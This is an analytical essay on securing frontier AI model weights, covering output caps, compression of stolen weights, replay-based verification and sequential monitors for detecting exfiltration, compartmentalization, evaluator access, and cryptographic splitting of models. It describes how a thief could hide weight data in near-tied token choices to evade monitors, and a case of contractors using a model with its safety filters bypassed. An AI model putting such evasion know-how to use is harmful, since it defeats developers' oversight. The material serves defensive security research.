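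The cap accounts for less of the 6,000 days than it seems to. Ten pages a day for each of 100 million users is 2.4 × 10^13 bits, nearly the size of the whole model. A thief who could use all of that for stolen data would finish in about 29 hours. The theft takes 5,000 times longer in the example because the thief can use only 0.2% of the accounts and a tenth of the data each receives. If the cap is set near what customers need, the developer therefore also has to inspect the outgoing data, unless it can compress that data a great deal.

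The value of p, the daily chance that the developer detects the theft, is a guess, and Brown and colleagues call it highly situational. It matters as much as the number of days, because the chance of success is roughly e^(-p × days). If p were 1%, the thief with the compressed file and a text-only service would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%. The formula treats p as fixed, although a thief who sends more data each day is presumably easier to notice.

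### Compressing the file, and making it harder to compress

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how well this works on two small open-weight models. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25.

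| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the compressed model was about 14 times smaller than the original and scored only 1.6 points lower. Repairing it took a billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of the original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed copy.

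The worked example assumes more compression than this, to one thirty-second of the original size, or half a bit per weight. That is slightly beyond the most extreme test, in which the smaller model's score fell by eight points. A thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each would need 431 days to extract them through the text-only service and would have a 65% chance of success. Compressing them further would produce a worse model, possibly no better than a free one.

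Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better still, perhaps 160-fold for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. They based this on the numerical difference between the original and compressed weights, because they lacked the resources to run full benchmarks on the Llama models. A small numerical difference doesn't guarantee a working model. Larger models may also have smaller individual weights, which would reduce the difference without making the copy any better. In the benchmarks they did run, the larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight, but it had received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one, so this doesn't show that larger models compress worse. Nobody seems to have published a test on a model near frontier size.

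Making weights harder to compress has not helped much so far. Compression exploits correlations within the weights, so Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for them, which made the model 3–10% harder to compress. A file 10% larger would lengthen the 188-day theft to 206 days and reduce the thief's chance of success from 83% to 81%. Brown and colleagues rated forensic watermarks more highly, which help to trace a copy after the theft. Greenblatt's proposal also mentions rearranging the weights periodically, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together.

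### Checking replies against a recomputation

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look for hidden data. The developer logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample of the replies. A thief who hides data by changing the choice of words will produce tokens that the seed would not have produced.

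Honest replies don't perfectly match a rerun, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. When two tokens are nearly tied, either may win, and a thief can hide data in the choice between them. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could be hidden this way by counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position. If it would accept four, the thief can send at most two bits there. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, the limit was under 0.5% of what the output could otherwise carry, with false positives below 1%. They describe this as slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200.

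That figure assumes a thief who can use every bit of the output. The thief in Brown and colleagues' example hides only about 3.6 bits in each token. Cutting that to 0.08 bits, which is 0.5% of a token's roughly 16 bits, would slow the thief by about 45 times, which would still turn 188 days into 23 years.

The check takes fairly little compute. The trusted server can process a finished reply in one pass, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate is three to five times more efficient than generating it, and the server only needs to check a sample of replies. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

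Deciding when to raise the alarm is harder, because honest traffic also produces suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues left that decision to the developer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the simplest rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which is to raise an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. The rule missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, on all four models they tested, and raised false alarms on nearly all the honest traffic.

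Their replacement accumulates evidence over many replies. A score starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A - q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for "suspicious", and raises the alarm at 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitoring goes on, provided that the traffic stays similar to the sample used to set q. The monitor caught every attack by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

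A thief who knows the seed can limit changes to near-ties, which makes the theft much harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attack that leaked 0.03 bits per token went undetected in every test of 250 replies. At that rate, the 200,000 accounts in the worked example would need about 60 years to receive even the compressed file. Doubling the token output rate would halve that time, so verification works best with a cap on total output.

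Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the log is complete, that the checking server is honest, that the thief can neither choose the seeds nor predict which messages the server will check, and that nothing leaks through side channels such as message timing. Cankaya and colleagues, who are concerned with data-centre operators hiding work from inspectors, propose a device at the edge of the data centre that would remove timing signals and rewrite the adjustable parts of network messages. It would also compute a hash, a short code derived from the data, for all traffic entering and leaving, so that an inspector could later check the operator's records against it. The device would help with side channels and the completeness of the log, but the checking server and the seeds would still need their own protection.

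### Ways around a cap

A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone who can reach the machines and leave with a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their formula, and Greenblatt's proposal requires a building with one entrance, searches on the way out and staff who work in groups. Even so, he gave only about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply guarantee that thieves would have to defeat the physical security, and about a 60% chance that, given some effort, it would at least be a useful line of defence. Both were personal estimates, and he said he was not a security expert.

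Any copy of the weights without a limit on outgoing data also leaves a serious gap, because thieves will prefer the copy they can get out fastest. Such limits are hard to set on research clusters, where staff have legitimate reasons to move large files. Greenblatt suggests giving researchers who use the model heavily a workspace beside the data centre, with its own limit on outgoing data.

Small secrets can be stolen under any practical cap on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly protected system and then needs to steal only the key, which is tiny. RAND notes that the techniques behind a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An intruder can also run the model on the developer's own servers without removing the weights. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the file, since the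 intruder has to avoid detection for as long as they use the model.

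## Compartmentalization and the number of people who can reach the weights

A cap on outgoing data does little against an employee whose job includes moving weights between machines. A developer can reduce the number of such employees and limit what each can do alone. Governments and banks have long done both.

Need-to-know is the rule that people get access to a secret only if their work requires it, however senior or trustworthy they are. It makes a loss less likely because fewer people can leak the secret or be tricked into revealing it. Classification compartments apply the rule to groups of secrets. An American official with a Top Secret clearance still can't read the material in a compartment until its managers admit them. Compartments also limit how much is lost, because a spy inside one gets only the material it contains.

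Separation of duties divides a sensitive job between people. A bank clerk who enters a large payment can't also release it, and an engineer who writes the software that handles a model's weights might not be allowed to install it. Two-person approval requires a second person to agree to an action, such as opening the weights file. Under either rule, an insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. This makes theft less likely, but two people working together can still take all the weights.

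Compartmentalizing weights is more useful between models than within one. Someone working on a small model doesn't need access to the company's best one. But anyone who can read the best model's file gets the whole model, unless the developer has divided the file.

### A short list of people compared with a second approval

Suppose each person with read access to the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised through bribery, blackmail, a stolen password or a change in loyalty. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of n people is compromised in a given year is 1 - 0.999^n. If every access requires two people, a theft requires at least two compromised people.

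| People with read access | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Two-person approval among 500 people leaves a 9% chance of loss, which is worse than letting any one of 20 people open the file alone. A developer with many authorized people should therefore shorten the list before relying on second approvals. The last column slightly overstates the risk, because two compromised employees would have to be working for the same thief.

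The 0.1% is invented, and the independence assumption leaves out risks that accounts share. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in software that everyone uses, with a 0.1% yearly chance that an intruder exploits it and takes over every account. Each person's risk is the same as before, but the yearly chance of any compromise is now 0.1% whether 20 people have access or 500, so shortening the list doesn't reduce it. Two-person approval doesn't help either, since the intruder can request access from one account and approve it from another.

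If only 20 people can read the weights, an intelligence service can concentrate on them. Each person's risk would have to rise about 25-fold, from 0.1% to 2.5%, before the total risk matched that of 500 people. That increase seems unlikely if the thief is a criminal gang, but less so if it is a state with a year to spend on 20 known people. However, the developer can vet and monitor 20 people much more carefully than 500.

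### Fuchs, the 9/11 Commission, Manning and Snowden

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, wanted workers to know only what their own jobs required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapon, laboratory director Robert Oppenheimer won an exception that let scientific staff discuss one another's work and attend a weekly colloquium.

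Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British team. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The laboratory had chosen to have few internal compartments. Stricter ones would have kept some things from Fuchs, but he would still have known about implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb and one of the project's most valuable secrets, because he worked on it. Compartmentalization can't protect a secret from a spy whose job requires knowing it. Vetting might have stopped Fuchs, but British officials had cleared him despite a report that he was a communist.

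The 9/11 Commission concluded that compartmentalization had done too much harm. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't ask to have the two men watchlisted until August 2001. That month an FBI analyst told a colleague on a criminal case to stay out of the search for one of them, citing rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. The Commission thought she had misunderstood those rules. People tend to withhold information when they are unsure what they may share and are punished only for sharing too much. The Commission also objected that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need the information.

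Agencies responded by sharing more. The State Department made diplomatic cables available on a military network with hundreds of thousands of users, among them Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In 2010 Manning gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports, much of it copied onto discs. Compartments would have helped here, because without them an analyst of the Iraq war could read and bulk-copy cables from embassies all over the world. The State Department then disconnected its database from the network, so other users lost access as well.

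The clearest example of someone bypassing compartments is Edward Snowden, who disclosed classified files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. The NSA had many compartments, but Snowden, a contractor, had worked as a systems administrator, and administrators maintain the systems that restrict everyone else's access. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number, then about 1,000, by roughly 90%. An AI developer's count of who can reach its weights should include administrators, cloud company staff who control the machines, and any automated account that can read the file, as well as the researchers on its access list.

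These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. If a compartment kept a spy from finding anything worth stealing, the case would rarely make the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often compartments work.

### Readers and users at AI developers

Access to model weights is easier to restrict than access to diplomatic cables, because people can use weights without reading them. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require flexible access to the full weights, and recommends copy-resistant interfaces. These let thousands of employees use a model while only a few can copy it. A researcher might send prompts through such an interface and receive replies, or submit a training job and receive the test scores, while the weights stay on the server.

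Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization for access to model weights, formal controls on system changes, and limits on the software that employees' computers can run. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it required approval from several people before granting access to storage that held weights.

Anthropic's commitment had a significant gap, though, because it excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The version of its safety policy in force in May 2025 promised protection against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders without access to the systems that process weights. The two-party rule presumably makes theft harder for the excluded insiders too, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop them. These are the people counted in the exposure calculation, so their number matters a great deal, but no major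 developer appears to publish it.

Developers restrict who can discuss a project as well as who can open its files. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive work into "tents". While the company was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space. That rule protects ideas more than weights, because people can't pass on weights in conversation.

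### Why know-how is harder to contain

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. The same insight may exist in code, a planning document, slides for executives and the memories of a dozen researchers. A developer can put the weights behind an interface because they are a file in a known place, but it cannot do the same with what researchers remember.

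RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is one of the most important insights in the field, yet it is compact enough to pass on in a conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, down to an amateur with $1,000.

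RAND's answer is to compartmentalize more strictly at each security level. It numbers the levels for insights in the same way as those for weights:

| Level | Compartments | Other demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training and exit procedures |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | Spot checks, monitoring of behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
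| 4 | Encryption separates compartments, and the most sensitive insights need two people | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Security clearances, no remote work, possibly living on site |

At level 4, a spy who got a job at the company should be able to reach only one area of its research. This level also requires holidays and rotation of duties, so that someone else does the job and may notice anything odd. But Fuchs would have been a problem even at level 5, the top level, because access to one area can be enough. Level 5 also suits AI research poorly, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

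A company can reasonably set different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if the company thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. The weaker protection for insights would leave an opening for a thief who had the computing power and engineers to use them without the weights.

### What compartments cost

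Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described how secrecy had slowed work there. A group of young soldiers did calculations for the bomb without knowing what they were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they completed nine in three months, partly because they began to invent better methods. Feynman may have exaggerated, and practice must have helped the soldiers too, but a ninefold increase is big enough that knowing the purpose could still have had a large effect.

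In the more worrying story, workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions in a way that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. The people who knew this were at Los Alamos. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and the plant changed its design.

If the team that finds a dangerous behaviour in one of an AI company's models can't tell the team training the next one, the second team may reproduce it. Separate teams may also unknowingly solve the same problem twice or run the same failed experiment. Limiting who can see a safety test leaves fewer people to notice its flaws.

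Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop disagreed sharply about whether the added security justified measures that reduce productivity. Both sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong measures would slow research. Restricting access to the weights alone should slow it less, because working through an interface interrupts a researcher much less than a ban on talking to the next team. The restrictions will most affect researchers who need to make direct changes to the weights or to the software that runs them.

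### Outside evaluators as a test case

Outsiders normally see much less of a company's work than its employees do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this makes outside safety tests inadequate. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, says that checks on a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

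In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six METR employees with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators examine the material privately and publish their conclusions.

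Every person admitted adds some exposure. If 20 employees already had access and, as a worst case, all six could also read the weights and carried the same 0.1% risk as employees, the yearly chance of a compromise would rise from 2% to 2.6%. An outside organization could add more risk, because thieves can also attack its systems. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. Later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

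An evaluator can have access to a model without having access to its weights. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample from checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and Apollo gets selected models together with the tools and computing power to test them. Sampling means running the model and collecting its output, which a copy-resistant interface can allow.

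An incident at Anthropic shows why the distinction between using a model and having its weights matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. This was a serious failure, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic could contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still on servers it controlled, whereas it could not have recalled a copy of the weights.

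Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, is a harder case. Goodfire, another of the four evaluators, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. An interface can return a model's intermediate numbers without returning its weights. But many layers multiply their inputs by a table of weights, and someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could calculate that table. The interface therefore protects the weights from being copied only if the developer limits how much data it returns or keeps the results inside the secure environment.

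The restrictions that have drawn complaints mostly concern information other than weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a concern about know-how. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

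OpenAI limits what evaluators can see and publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months with "scoped rules of access". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may explain publicly how such limits affect its findings. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

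OpenAI could relax most of these limits without letting anyone copy a model. It would risk exposing its know-how, since an interface can't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Weight security is a reason to control evaluators' access to a model, but a poor reason to deny it. If Apollo is right that evaluators need to see models during training, the interface has to cover the research clusters too.

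## Splitting a model so that no single breach yields all of it

Even with a short access list, a few people and machines can read the whole weights file. A developer can divide the file so that one bribed employee or one break-in yields only a part. This is less effective if the parts have to be recombined. A stored model can stay divided for years, but keeping the weights apart is much harder while the model is answering questions, because they are normally all loaded at once.

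### Splitting in storage

The simplest method is to cut the file in three and keep the pieces at three sites. A thief who breaches one site then has a third of the weights in readable form, which may be worth something. Secret sharing prevents this. For each weight, the developer picks two random numbers, stores one at site A and the other at site B, and stores at site C the number that makes all three add up to the weight. If the weight is 7 and the random numbers are 52 and 18, site C gets -63. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that every share is equally likely to be any number in the range. Any two shares then reveal nothing about the weight, however much computing power the thief has. *Federated Inference* (2026), a proposal for organizations to combine their models' answers without showing one another the models, divides weights this way.

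Each share is as large as the original, so three shares of a 3.6-terabyte model take up 10.8 terabytes. To avoid the extra storage, a developer can encrypt the model and split only the key into shares, since the key is tiny.

Suppose a thief needs all three shares and has a 0.1 chance of breaching each site in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of getting everything is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the sites may run the same software or answer to the same administrators. If a shared weakness has a 0.02 chance of opening all three at once, the total becomes

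0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

The total of 0.0210 is 21 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness. Adding a fourth site would lower it only to 0.0201, while halving the shared weakness would lower it to 0.011. The developer therefore gains more from giving each site different software and administrators than from adding sites.

If the developer needs all three shares to rebuild the model, a fire at one site can make the model unrecoverable. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme in 1979 that lets the developer choose how many shares are enough, such as two out of three. The model then survives the loss of one site, but a thief also needs only two shares, which raises the chance of theft through independent breaches from 0.1% to 2.8%.

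A patient thief could also collect one share this year and another next year. The developer can prevent this by refreshing the shares, which means adding a new random number to each, chosen so that the numbers sum to zero, such as 5, -9 and 4. The total stays the same, but an old share can't be combined with new ones to recover it, so the thief has to breach all three sites between one refresh and the next. With monthly refreshes, and assuming that no intruder stays in a site from one month to the next, the yearly chance from independent breaches falls from one in a thousand to about eight in a million, though the shared weakness still adds 2%.

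None of this protects a model once the developer puts it back together to run. The server collects the shares, rebuilds the weights and holds them in memory for as long as the service is on, which for a public chatbot is all the time. A thief who breaches that server doesn't need to breach the storage sites. Splitting in storage is still useful for backups, retired models and new models awaiting release, and it deals with the forgotten extra copies that RAND warns about.

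Developers already spread a running frontier model over many processors because it doesn't fit on one. This gives little protection against theft, since the same software usually controls every processor, and a thief who takes over that software can read all the parts.

### Keeping the weights apart while the model runs

The option with the least overhead is to give different layers to different parties. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a study from the AI company DeepMind, describes a version in which one party runs the first layer and sends its output to a second party, which runs the rest. Neither can use the model without the other. The method adds hardly any computation and a manageable amount of communication. But each party holds its own layers in readable form, so a thief who breaches one party gets its share of the weights.

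Secure multiparty computation avoids this by keeping the weights in secret shares during the calculation itself. Addition is easy, because each server can add its own shares without contacting the others. Multiplication is harder. If two servers hold x as x₁ + x₂ and y as y₁ + y₂, the product is

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

and each of the middle terms needs a number from both servers. The servers have to exchange values, which they disguise with random numbers that they use only once. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights, so it requires an enormous number of these exchanges.

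Much of the research avoids part of this overhead because it aims to hide customers' prompts from the company running the model, not to hide the weights from a thief. If the weights are public, each server can multiply by them on its own, as *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) treats the weights as public by default, so the method would probably run slower than reported if it also had to hide the weights. Even so, running Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on 64 tokens used up 160 gigabytes of single-use random material, ten times the size of the model.

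Distance adds to the delay, but sites are more likely to fail independently when they are far apart and under different management. For BERT-Base, an older language model with about 110 million weights, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in their test setup, and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. Adding more sites also adds work. In the laptop tests in *Federated Inference*, a small image model took about half a second with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five, compared with half a millisecond without any protection.

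Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypting the weights and encrypting the prompt. The best-developed systems encrypt the prompt. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Themis that runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts. They state that their server holds the weights in readable form and that the system does not protect them.

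Encrypting the weights would take more computation. After the first layer, the numbers passing through the model would also be encrypted, so every later layer would multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than the other operations. Someone would also need a key to decrypt the answers, and in the simplest arrangement that key would decrypt the weights too. The developer could use secret sharing to divide the key between several parties.

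The methods are improving quickly. *CryptoTensors* (2025) called homomorphic encryption impractical because a model with 100 million weights needed several minutes for one pass. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, ran BERT-Base, which is about that size, in 15 seconds on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. For larger models, *Cachemir* (2026) reports a speed for generating text under homomorphic encryption, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, report one for PUMA, a three-party system that was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights.

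| Source | Method | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, from Zhou and colleagues | Three parties | Generate one token, 7 billion weights | About 5 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | Two parties | Process 64 tokens, 8 billion weights | 10.6 seconds |
| *Cachemir* | Homomorphic | Generate one token, 8 billion weights | 1.6 minutes |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | Process 128 tokens, 8 billion weights, one H100 | 366 seconds |
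| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Process 128 tokens, 8 billion weights, one H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | The same on eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

Fan's and You's results came out two months apart, but their systems use different encryption designs, so the difference is not purely a gain in speed on the same task. In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled out both cryptographic methods for training large networks. The small language models in the table would have been out of reach then.

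They are still far too slow for a commercial chatbot. An unprotected model of this size can process 128 tokens on an H100 in roughly a hundredth of a second, so 94.5 seconds is a slowdown of around 10,000 times. If the price rose in proportion, RAND's estimate of under half a cent for 750 words would become as much as $50. Frontier models are also much larger, and only two of the eight cryptographic protocols that Zhou and colleagues reviewed had run a model with at least 7 billion weights. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the slowdown from trusted hardware was under 7%.

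### What a stolen part is worth

For a large model in everyday use, that leaves splitting by layers, and a thief who breaches one party gets working layers. Their value depends on how much training it would take to replace the missing ones. Completion cost expresses this as a fraction:

completion cost = training needed from the partial copy / training needed from scratch

Both amounts are for reaching the same performance. A completion cost of 1 means the stolen part saves the thief no training, and a value near 0 means it is almost as useful as the whole model.

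Martic and colleagues measured this by training a model, resetting one layer or block to random values, and retraining until the performance recovered. They assumed the thief has the training data and every weight except those that were reset. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three game-playing agents: A3C and Rainbow, which play Atari games, and IMPALA, which navigates three-dimensional mazes and does similar tasks. The ranges below cover the different layers or blocks they reset, using the retraining method they found that took the least compute for each one. An "80% recovery" means getting 80% of the way from an untrained model's performance to the original's best.

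| Model | Full recovery | 80% recovery | 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 1–8% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 5–57% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow | 70–71% | 59–66% | 49–58% |

Full recovery took roughly 40% of the original training for the image models and 39–51% for IMPALA. Nobody has shown that the same share applies to language models, but if 40% applied to GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, a thief would have to spend about $31 million to complete a partial copy.

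Partial recovery of the image models took far fewer resources. ResNet50 regained 80% of its performance with at most 8% of the resources originally needed to reach that level. But a frontier model's lead over free models probably lies in the last part of its performance, so a thief who recovers 80% could end up with something no better than a free model.

ResNet50 was easier to partially restore than AlexNet, probably because its shortcuts carry information past each block, so the remaining layers still receive useful input when a layer is missing. Modern language models have the same kind of shortcuts.

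The game-playing agents were harder to restore because they learn from their own play, and resetting a layer made them play too badly to produce useful training data. When Rainbow could retrain on a stored record of the original agent's play, full recovery took 39–52% instead of about 70%. Someone with part of a commercial language model may have a similar advantage because they can buy the complete model's answers from the developer.

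The number of missing weights made little difference. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights, or 0.14% of the total, and one of its later layers has 16.8 million, or 65%, but replacing either took about 40% as much training as the original network. Changing the size of the whole network had no significant effect. Position mattered more, at least in A3C, where replacing the first layer took 66% of the original training and replacing one of the output layers took 11%. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit by guarding one small, well-chosen part especially closely. But leaving a thief with a smaller share of the weights would not necessarily increase the training needed to complete the model.

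All these figures are upper bounds for the thief that Martic and colleagues had in mind. The true completion cost is that of the cheapest retraining method that exists, and they tried at most four. Trying more methods can lower the figures but not raise them.

The AlexNet results suggest that better methods exist. For 90% recovery, the completion cost was 50% for every layer. The original training run first reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, after 60,000 batches of images, and the retraining run reduced it after 30,000. The uniform 50% seems to reflect those settings rather than how hard the layers are to replace, and a thief could choose different settings.

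A real thief might also be worse off than the one in the experiments. Few outsiders have a frontier developer's training data, and someone who breached one site out of three would be missing far more than one layer. Martic and colleagues expected that a thief who lacked only some weights from every layer could complete the model easily. Brown and colleagues repaired compressed copies using about 0.01% of the original training data, which fits that expectation because the copies kept a rough version of every layer. A developer who splits a model for security should therefore cut between layers rather than through them.

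### Parts that stop fitting together

A thief who can't breach every party at once may still collect the parts over several months. Refreshing secret shares prevents this for stored weights, and Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, found a way to do something similar while a model is running. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants strangers to pool their computers to train and run large models. Each participant holds a block of consecutive layers. The group hopes to charge for access to the finished model, which it can't do if a participant gets a full copy. A dishonest participant could try to get one by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every block.

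The defence relies on being able to change two neighbouring blocks without changing what they do together. Suppose the first block multiplies a number by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the input grows 30-fold. The participants can double the 6 and halve the 5 to get 12 and 2.5, then multiply the first by 5 and divide the second by 5 to get 60 and 0.5. Both pairs still multiply to 30. But a thief who took the first block after one change and the second block after two has 12 and 0.5, which multiply to 6 instead of 30.

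In a real model, the blocks meet at tables of weights, and the changes are large random matrices. If V is the last table in one block and U is the first table in the next, the participants pick a random matrix T that has an inverse and replace

V with VT, and U with T⁻¹U

The product is still VU, since T and T⁻¹ cancel. The participants then throw T away, and the group repeats the process with a new matrix at regular intervals. To combine blocks from different intervals, a thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between. For Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model with about a billion weights, each matrix contains over 4 million numbers, which is too many to guess. A participant sees the matrix for one change, which would let them match up blocks from adjacent intervals. Newcomers therefore wait two intervals before they get a block.

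The method added about 3% to the model's running time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use when it made a change every 30 seconds. It added 1.6% to training time with a change every 100 steps. The outputs of two small language models were practically unchanged after 10,000 changes, as long as the system kept a high-precision copy of the weights to stop rounding errors building up. These overheads are far smaller than those of multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption.

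Long and colleagues then stitched together layers of Llama 3.2 1B from different times. The result predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a chosen level of accuracy took at least 60% of the computing power needed to reach that level from scratch. So a thief who had collected every layer, but in mismatched versions, would save at most 40% of that computing power by retraining them. The 60% is a completion cost in the same sense as Martic's 40%, but the two experiments differed in their models, targets and missing information, so the figures don't show that mismatched layers are harder to repair than missing ones.

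This figure is an upper bound, like the earlier ones. Long and colleagues point out that a participant who saw the same input cross a boundary at both times might be able to calculate the missing matrices directly, bringing the completion cost close to zero. They consider this impractical to arrange and easy to prevent.

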